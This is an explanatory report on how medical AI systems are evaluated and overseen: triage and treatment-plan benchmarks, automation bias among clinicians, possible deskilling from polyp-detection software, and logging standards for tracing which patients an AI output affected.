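ChatGPT Health became available in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 9–11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They used 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). In cases with only one acceptable answer, it chose correctly for 35% of the patients who could stay at home and 48% of the emergencies. It under-triaged the other 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, and this was the result that drew public attention.

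ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 answers about two illnesses. It did so in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. It recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

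In borderline cases, where either of two neighbouring letters was acceptable, the chatbot's recommendation also shifted more often when the patient mentioned that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor (13% of answers, compared with 3% otherwise). Race, sex and obstacles to getting care made no statistically significant difference.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the six chose an acceptable answer 82% of the time, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health. On the four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis that produced the 52% figure, the under-triage rate depended heavily on how the researchers worded the case and what answer format they requested.

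| Under-triage of the four emergency cases | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

In the rewritten cases, every prose answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to get care the same day. The patient with ketoacidosis symptoms was typically advised to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. Two grading models had to convert this advice into a single letter and often chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 answers and rated 20 as safe. The original test also barred the chatbot from asking questions, whereas in 60% of the prose answers the next step depended on something the patient would check or report.

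The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health puts patients in danger. But the prompt format can't explain all of its errors. One asthma patient had a low peak flow and a raised carbon dioxide level, signs that the lungs may soon fail, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in only 3 of 16 answers. With the same style of prompt, the six newer models did so in all 12 runs.

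When the asthma patient gave no measurements, the newer models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. The reviewing doctor thought a less urgent answer was defensible for somebody who could still speak in full sentences, so the models may not have been wrong.

### Harmful and missing recommendations

The NOHARM benchmark examines whole treatment plans, not only triage. Wu and colleagues chose 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They changed details that could identify patients and added ten variants of each question with new details that should not affect the advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all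 three raters gave the action the most extreme rating.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer described a cautious second attempt, with extra medication and a slower drip, as reasonable. GPT-5.5, a newer model, recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in its plan.

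In results updated in 2026, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and every model did worse on case variants with irrelevant details.

These percentages measure potential harm if a doctor followed the plan exactly and did nothing else. No patient was harmed in the test. The percentages are probably too high, because the automated grader often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might cover without being told. Imperfect advice may still be better than none, since a plan recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases.

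### Models of late 2026

The oldest models tested now look weak. Draelos and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). NOHARM covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 by the time Doximity published *Which AI gives the safest medical advice*, which advertises that the company's own product scored higher than both. The makers of those two models have since released newer versions.

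*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark published on 1 October by the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, includes results for some of those newer versions. Each model read 900 summaries of invented patients and decided whether to warn the clinician about a dangerous condition. A miss means that the model gave no serious warning for a patient who needed more than routine care. A false alarm means that it gave a serious warning for a patient who needed only routine care.

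| Model | Misses, of 640 serious cases | False alarms, of 260 benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The best models of October 2026 missed about one serious case in 50. The earlier GPT-5.2 missed about as few but raised far more false alarms. The small Llama 3.1 8B missed half, so a hospital buying a product needs to know which model it uses.

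Real patients would probably be harder for the models. The summaries stated that the patient had no unlisted symptoms, which removes the problem of missing information, and the models couldn't ask questions. Cortico also set aside cases whose right answer was unclear. In an audit, reviewers judged 27% of the answers to the unclear cases unsafe, compared with 15% for the cases it kept. AI systems, including some of the models being ranked, wrote the reference answers in that audit.

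OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that its answers have improved. The company had physicians write replies to representative conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared these with the models' replies. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users could get from May 2026, above both the physicians and older models. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and less often failed to ask for context it needed.

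This is strong evidence that the answers have improved, though it comes from the company that sells the product. It doesn't cover what people do after reading an answer, which is where Bean's participants went wrong. Developers' scores can also change after publication, as in September 2026, when OpenAI corrected the figures for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, its own set of graded health conversations.

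### How evaluators combine their methods

No single test captures all this, so developers now combine several. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe a system that combines questions with fixed answers, automated graders and expert reviewers. The system uses each method to assess whether an answer is accurate and safe, and whether the person can use it. They point out that published evaluations of language models focus on accuracy and much less on safety and usefulness.

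Fixed questions are inexpensive to run and work well for detecting whether a model has lost knowledge after an update, but they are a poor measure of how it behaves in an open conversation.

Automated graders, the AI systems that mark free text, can mark far more answers than doctors have time to read, and some developers also use them to monitor systems in live use. Wu and colleagues compared their grader with 1,410 judgements by three physicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.80 between the grader and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians themselves.

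Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that language models used as graders tend to favour long answers and answers from the same model. Wu and colleagues checked for the second bias by switching graders, and OpenAI's models still ranked highest when Claude or Gemini graded the answers. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of several models. A panel may offset the biases of any one model, but it won't help if all of them miss the same errors.

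Expert reviewers can judge unusual cases and spot problems that the criteria don't cover. They can also try to provoke harmful answers, for example by posing as a doctor or pleading for help. But expert review is slow and expensive, and experts disagree with each other. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a doctor re-examine 15 disputed answers, the doctor's choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. Cortico found a similar problem in an earlier version of its test, whose labels differed from a later review in 37 of 142 cases. That version had penalised models for suspecting a torn aorta in patients with tearing chest pain, as a careful doctor would.

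Developers also use a language model to play the patient, sometimes instructing it to hold back details until the model being tested asks for them. This can test whether a model asks the right questions, but it is a poor guide to how people behave. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients, who chose the right response 57% of the time, more often than the real participants did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong, whereas real people varied. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship with those of real users.

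None of these methods measures what happens to patients. Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who worked on NOHARM, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test for patient-facing tools will be real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

### Evidence from clinics

The strongest evidence that language models can help in ordinary care comes from Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics. Some of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the patient's record during the visit and warn them of possible mistakes. The clinicians still made every decision. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors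 among clinicians who had the tool.

GPT-4o was also one of the models that failed to help Bean's participants. In Nairobi it worked from a clinician's notes and commented without being asked, so it depended much less on what a worried person thought to mention. This suggests that how people use a model can matter as much as which model they use.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, carried out the study with Penda. The raters worked from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes prompted by the tool rather than better care. Penda had earlier seen a large effect from simple reminders combined with other efforts to improve quality, though the reminders covered only some common conditions.

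The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. The tool may still have affected their health, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, which makes even a real benefit hard to detect. So far, the evidence supports the claim that there were fewer rated errors, but not that patients were healthier.

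A randomised study by Wu and colleagues in April 2026 suggests the same, though it used written cases. Each of 101 American physicians wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher when they could use AI. They still scored lower than the best models working alone, partly because the physicians left out many of the appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

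## What a clinician's check catches and misses

The physicians who wrote treatment plans with GPT-5.4 left out many of its good suggestions. Doctors also accept bad suggestions, which matters more for safety because the law often relies on a clinician to refuse them, as in Britain's exemption for AI scribes.

### Five steps to catching an error

Suppose a woman tells her GP that she takes 15 milligrams of a drug, and the AI scribe writes 50. To stop the error, the GP has to notice the dose, know from some other source what it should be, have time to compare the two, conclude that the software is wrong, and be able to change the note. If each of these five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, the GP catches about 59% of such errors (0.9⁵).

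Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong, as when a note leaves out a penicillin allergy. When an alarm fails to go off, staff have nothing to review. Too many alerts also make the important ones easier to overlook. In a survey of 124 endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) at US veterans' hospitals, half thought their polyp-detection software raised too many false alerts, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

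A GP who saw the patient can check the note against her memory, though less well at the end of a long clinic. A colleague who signs the letter the next day has no memory of the consultation to check it against. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer too early can also lose her independent view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a Columbia University study in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement became more likely to defer to it.

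Clinicians have little time to check an urgent decision, such as how to respond to a sepsis alert, but they may also hurry through routine reviews. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the American patient-safety non-profit ECRI, gives the example of a hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted. A brief glance meets the requirement, but the hospital still doesn't know how often its reviewers catch serious errors.

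More time does not guarantee that a doctor will disagree with an AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

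| | Sound advice on all six cases | Planted errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 23 points.

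Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. The patients were invented, and the doctors might have been more careful with real ones. But half the cases contained an error, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the doctors had more chances to become suspicious than they would on a ward.

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI's output also needs the power to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. For example, a nurse may be able to dismiss a false sepsis alert but have no say over the threshold that will produce more of them.

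### When the software improves

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 4% are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the 400 errors, so 200 get through. The maker then releases a version that is wrong only 1% of the time. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking hard for one, so suppose they now catch only a tenth of the 100 errors, and 90 get through.

| Error rate | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors that get through |
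|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | half | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | half | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | a tenth | 90 |
| 3% | 300 | a tenth | 270 |

With the 1% version and relaxed reviewers, 90 errors get through. Patients are safer than before, but the number of errors that get through falls by only 55%, even though the AI makes 75% fewer.

The last row shows how an upgrade could make care worse. The old arrangement let through errors in 2% of outputs, so any version with an error rate below 2% is safer even if nobody checks it. Between 2% and 4%, whether the new version is safer depends on how much less carefully the reviewers check. This supports checking fewer outputs once software has proved reliable, as Utah's prescribing pilots do, provided that somebody has measured the error rate.

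The catch rates in the table are invented, but there is some evidence that people look less carefully when they have AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when software marked polyps for them, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI.

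### Working without the software again

Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors who get used to AI do worse without it. Four Polish centres began using polyp-detection software in late 2021, and the equipment turned it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

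The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show what the rate would have been in those same months without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists the season, the mix of patients and existing trends as other possible explanations. In this case, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent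 inspecting the bowel.

Some of the study's numbers are hard to explain by lost skill alone. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier 28.4%. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors searched less carefully even with the software on. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were as common in the second period as in the first. About two-thirds of the fall in detection came from five of the 19 doctors.

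Even if the fall is real, it may reflect effort more than skill. A doctor who expects the software back tomorrow may search less thoroughly today without having forgotten how. In a reply also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues answered that their own work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for well-designed trials.

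Two other studies found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The measure this time was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

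| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, and neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was withdrawn were 0.93 times the odds before AI (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse only while they are still using AI for other patients, and recover once they stop using it.

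The Norwegian study is also a before-and-after comparison. It lasted more than three years, and the less experienced doctors would have improved in that time anyway, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Its measure excluded the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

The second study had a design closer to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. This counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without the software is enough to make doctors worse. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, points out that the team included people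 who had developed the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, observes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and more large adenomas, in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the centre did not randomise its patients, so the difference may instead have arisen because people with more serious disease were more likely to go to those rooms. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial in centres that already had high detection rates, found about as many advanced adenomas with AI as without. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the software neither distracts doctors from dangerous growths nor helps them find many more.

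So far, then, the case that AI erodes the skills of experienced endoscopists is weak. These studies say little about doctors who train with AI from the start, since even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies without it. In a US survey, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

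A doctor who can't find a polyp unaided can't tell when the software has missed one. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Cleveland, thinks medicine will adapt. He once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later they rarely need to, he says in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026). That case is different because nobody uses the ability to open an abdomen to check whether keyhole instruments are working.

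### What a human adds

Doctors who use AI often do better than doctors who don't, but they don't necessarily do better than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians diagnosing written cases with and without GPT-4. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians who used it.

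Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to do better on the same cases with 70 American clinicians. Their version of GPT-4 listed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised both. One group of clinicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and the other group answered first.

| | Average score |
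|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The clinicians gained 7 to 10 points and did about as well as the AI alone. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it. The score fell in 12 cases, so consulting an AI can also lead a doctor to give up a right answer.

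A check does more harm than good when reviewers spoil more correct answers than they fix wrong ones. Take the system that errs in 1% of outputs, with reviewers who catch a tenth of its errors. They fix 10 of the 100. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs, they add 99 errors, and the total rises to 189. Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs spoiled.

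If the AI is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, they can spoil up to about 2% of the correct outputs before the check adds more errors than it removes. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch a tenth of its errors, the limit is about 0.1%. This calculation counts all errors equally, so a check that mainly catches deadly errors could still be worthwhile above the limit.

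A clinician is therefore most likely to make results worse when the AI is already more accurate, both have the same information, and the clinician can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Written cases come close to these conditions because the model reads everything the clinician reads. In a clinic, a clinician may see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear from his wife that he has stopped taking his tablets, and the record may not mention either.

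A clinician and an AI can do better together than either alone when each catches things the other misses. The combined plans that Wu and colleagues calculated for physicians and GPT-5.4 also suggest this, but they were not tested in real care. Sweden's MASAI trial is firmer evidence that the pairing can work in practice, though no group in the trial had AI alone.

### Designing a stronger check

Everett and colleagues found no clear advantage in asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a step meant to reduce automation bias. Overall scores did not differ significantly between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the AI's answer first, although the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 9 points higher.

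This makes sense because the AI was better than the clinicians, so being influenced by it usually helped. In the Pakistani trial, half the advice given to one group was wrong, and being influenced by it hurt. Answering before seeing the AI's advice is therefore slightly worse when the software is right, but it helps guard against the software's mistakes. It also gives the doctor regular practice and leaves the hospital with a record of every disagreement.

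The AI should also answer without seeing the clinician's opinion. In a sample of cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the AI had already received the clinician's answer. Much of the agreement in the second group was probably due to the AI having received that answer.

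A hospital can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors, as Qazi and colleagues did. If it plants 100 and the reviewers catch 50, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If it plants ten and they catch five, the rate could be from about 20% to 80%. Finding 100 natural errors takes much longer, since at a 1% error rate somebody would have to recheck 10,000 outputs. The hospital must remove every planted error before it can affect a patient. It could avoid this risk by using old cases, but reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder.

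Van de Sande and colleagues also propose separately measuring doctors' performance with and without AI, and scheduling periods with the software off. Patients seen in those periods may lose some benefit. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the size of this benefit is uncertain, because trials have shown that AI improves detection but many observational studies have not.

Showing how uncertain an answer is can direct attention to the outputs that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour beside each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to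 13.9).

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, each rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. Such a panel may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, because language models can share blind spots. If all three approve a wrong answer, the traffic light will show green and the doctor will be less likely to question the answer. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

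A reviewer who keeps finding errors needs someone with the authority to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, using the example of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. The radiologist corrects the reading for one patient, a senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline over many patients. Schabacker urges hospitals to decide who has the authority to stop a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management advises naming who can override an output immediately, who can suspend the tool across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to switch back on, and suggests rehearsing this in drills. Hospitals also have to decide whether a radiologist on duty at night may switch the software off alone.

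## Recording which patients an AI system affected

Patient traceability is the ability to find the patient, system version, input and resulting decision for any AI output, and to find every patient a given version affected. Switching off a faulty system protects future patients, but the hospital must also find the patients the system has already affected, which it can do only if it kept a record.

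### Tracing in two directions

Sometimes staff start with a patient and trace which AI systems were used in their care. Suppose a woman on a ward has a severe reaction to penicillin. An AI scribe had drafted the clinic note that left out her allergy, a sepsis alarm had scored her every 15 minutes, and AI software had analysed her chest scan. To work out what happened, the hospital needs every AI output in her care, including those nobody acted on, such as the low sepsis scores. Each supplier may keep its product's log on its own computers, so staff may have to ask three companies for records.

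At other times staff start with a known fault, such as an update that made the scribe drop allergies from its notes, and have to find every patient it affected. Hospitals call this search a look-back. A line in the woman's note reading "drafted with AI" would help anyone who opened her file, but staff can't open every file to look for such lines.

Human errors are easier to follow up than AI errors because clinicians sign their reports. When a hospital learns that a radiologist has been missing fractures, it can pull up every report the radiologist signed.

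EU law already requires blood services and hospitals to be able to trace each unit of blood from donor to recipient and back, and to keep the records for at least 30 years. If a recipient develops hepatitis, the service can find the donor and then the donor's other recipients. EU rules also require hospitals to give patients with implants a card that identifies the device, and the FDA can order makers of some implants to track who has them.

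Software is harder to trace than a unit of blood, which normally goes to one person, or a pacemaker, which keeps its serial number for life. A software version can process thousands of patients in a week, be replaced overnight, and leave nothing in their bodies to check. Hospitals can also configure the same version differently. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed very different thresholds for the second Epic sepsis model, so a version number alone would not show which patients should have triggered an alert.

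### What the record needs

The table uses the example of software that looks for lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancer, on chest CT scans.

| Field | Example | Why a look-back needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hospital number | To contact the person and find their other AI outputs |
| Time | 3 March, 14:06 | To match the output to later decisions |
| Product identifier | Maker and product name | To tell apart two products that do the same task |
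| Model version | 4.2 | To separate faulty outputs from sound ones |
| Settings or prompt | Report nodules over 6 mm | To explain why one version behaved differently at two sites |
| Input | Link to the scan and the scanner's identity | To read the scan again |
| Output | "No nodule found" | To see whether the fault could have affected this patient |
| What the clinician saw and did | Opened the result, then reported the scan as clear | To see whether the output could have changed the patient's care |
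| Outcome | Cancer diagnosed in June | To find who came to harm |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical problems, gives a similar list of what people need to know after an injury, and adds whether any data were missing or altered before they reached the model. It also recommends synchronizing the clocks used for the logs. If the AI server's clock runs ten minutes fast, the log may show a doctor signing a report before a warning appeared, when in fact the doctor ignored the warning.

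The input field should include where the data came from. Two laboratory analysers can give slightly different results for the same blood sample, and a model may treat the difference as a change in the patient. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* therefore recommends recording the measuring platform and its calibration status along with the software version.

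A good record also shows whether the software found nothing wrong or produced no result. If the software crashed on a patient's scan, the absence of a warning is not evidence that the scan is normal, but a doctor who expects the software to run on every scan may take it as reassurance.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for AI errors, distinguishes traceability (what happened) from explainability (why it happened). Even a complete log provides only the first. For example, it can show that version 4.2 reported no nodule on a scan that contained one, but the maker still has to find the cause, and a court still has to decide who is responsible.

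### A look-back through 2,400 scans

Suppose a hospital group installs version 4.2 of the lung software. The new version misses nodules in images from one of the group's four CT scanners. The maker discovers this six weeks later, after the software has processed 2,400 scans. One of the group's servers, which handled a quarter of the scans from every scanner, had missed the update and kept running version 4.1.

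| Question | Field that answers it | Scans left |
|---|---|---|
| Which scans did the software process in the six weeks? | Time, product | 2,400 |
| Which of them did version 4.2 process? | Model version | 1,800 |
| Which came from the affected scanner? | Input | 450 |
| On which did the software report no nodule? | Output | 360 |
| On which did the radiologist see that result before finishing the report? | What the clinician saw | 80 |
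| Which patients have not since had another chest scan that a radiologist read without AI? | Outcome | 66 |

If a second reading takes ten minutes, 2,400 scans would take 400 hours and 66 would take 11.

The cut from 360 to 80 assumes that the fault could not have affected patients whose radiologists never saw the AI's result, because those patients received ordinary care. But some hospitals also use such software to sort the radiologists' queue. There, a false "no nodule" could have sent a scan to the bottom of the queue, and the patient could have waited weeks longer even though the radiologist read the scan independently. The hospital would then need to know how the software had ordered the queue.

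The exercise also assumes that the maker has described the fault correctly. To test this, the hospital could reread a random 100 of the 1,350 scans that version 4.2 read from the other three scanners. If it finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 40 scans. A larger sample would narrow the range.

The hospital could also run the 450 stored scans through version 4.1 or a repaired version, and ask radiologists to review those where the answer changes. This is quick but relies on the other version being right. It works less well for a language model, which can give a different answer each time, so the hospital needs the text the model originally produced as well as the means to regenerate it.

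Without an AI log, the group could still use its image archive, which records the date and scanner for each scan, to cut the list to 600 and the reading to 100 hours. But the archive might not show which version ran, what it reported or whether anyone saw the result, so the group would have to re-read all 600. Second readings also turn up harmless nodules that lead to more scans and sometimes a biopsy.

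Omissions by an AI scribe would be much harder to check than mistakes by an AI system that reads scans. A scan stays in the archive, where a second radiologist can read it, but once the scribe's supplier has deleted the recording of a consultation, the only way to check what the note left out is to ask the patient.

### Device identifiers and imaging standards

Existing standards could supply much of this record. One is the unique device identifier, a code on a medical device that gives its maker, model and further details such as a serial number. For software sold on its own, US rules require the code to include the version number. Chen et al., in *JMIR Medical Informatics*, cite a proposal to use these identifiers to speed up recalls, which often take a long time to start. The proposal's example is the recall of Philips's sleep apnoea machines.

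These identifiers cover only medical devices. Most AI scribes fall outside device law, so nothing obliges their makers to have one.

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which has fields for details of each piece of equipment that helped produce a file, including its software version and unique device identifier. Innolitics' *Computed Radiography Image CIOD*, a guide to the fields for one type of X-ray, shows that the standard makes these fields optional. An AI product can therefore write a valid DICOM file without recording its own software version.

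Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) is an organisation that specifies how hospital systems should use technical standards. Its *AI Results (AIR)* specification (2022) requires software to store its maker, model name, version and a unique number for the installed copy with every result. IHE compares this number to a serial number and recommends a new one at each update, so a hospital could use it to find every result from a faulty version. *AI Results* also sets out how software should record that it looked for something and did not find it, so that a hospital can tell a clear scan from a failed run.

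The 2022 specification left out the radiologist's response, which its drafters called "really important". IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) adds it, recording whether the radiologist accepted, changed, rejected or did not assess each finding, and who was responsible for the judgement. The archive hides rejected findings from staff treating the patient but keeps them for quality checks. Deleting them would remove most of the evidence, in a look-back, that a version had produced many false findings.

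As of June 2025, IHE was still offering the assessment specification for trial use. Both specifications are for imaging, and neither covers what the hospital did next for the patient.

### Provenance in health records

FHIR, a format that health record systems use to exchange data, is the main standard for notes, diagnoses and test results. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from HL7, which publishes FHIR, offers two levels of detail for recording the use of AI.

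The simpler level of recording is a tag that marks an item as AI-influenced. Software can tag a whole document or a single element, such as a diagnosis code that a model added to a laboratory report. The tag needs almost no storage space, but it does not identify the model or show whether a clinician checked the result.

A linked provenance record is the fuller level of recording. It can hold the time, the model's name and version, the prompt, the patient data the model received and the person who reviewed the output. A hospital could then list every item linked to one software version, or find the software behind one patient's note.

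The guide strongly recommends using both but does not enforce tagging, since tags may cause problems in some uses. The most detailed kind of record includes human review, automatic checks and any other software the model called. The guide describes it as very verbose and suggests that it may not be worth keeping after the early period of use. Discarding it then would save storage, but updates can introduce faults at any time. In the lung example, knowing what the radiologist saw removed 280 of the 360 remaining scans. A hospital could reasonably drop the details of automatic checks and keep a short record of who reviewed the output and when.

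HL7 put the guide to a ballot in January 2026 and had not yet published an official version. It covers only data in FHIR, not the older formats that many hospitals still use. HL7 describes a way for the hospital's server to generate the provenance record automatically, but the method is experimental and few systems support it, so each AI product usually has to write the record itself.

### Logging in the PACS-AI platform

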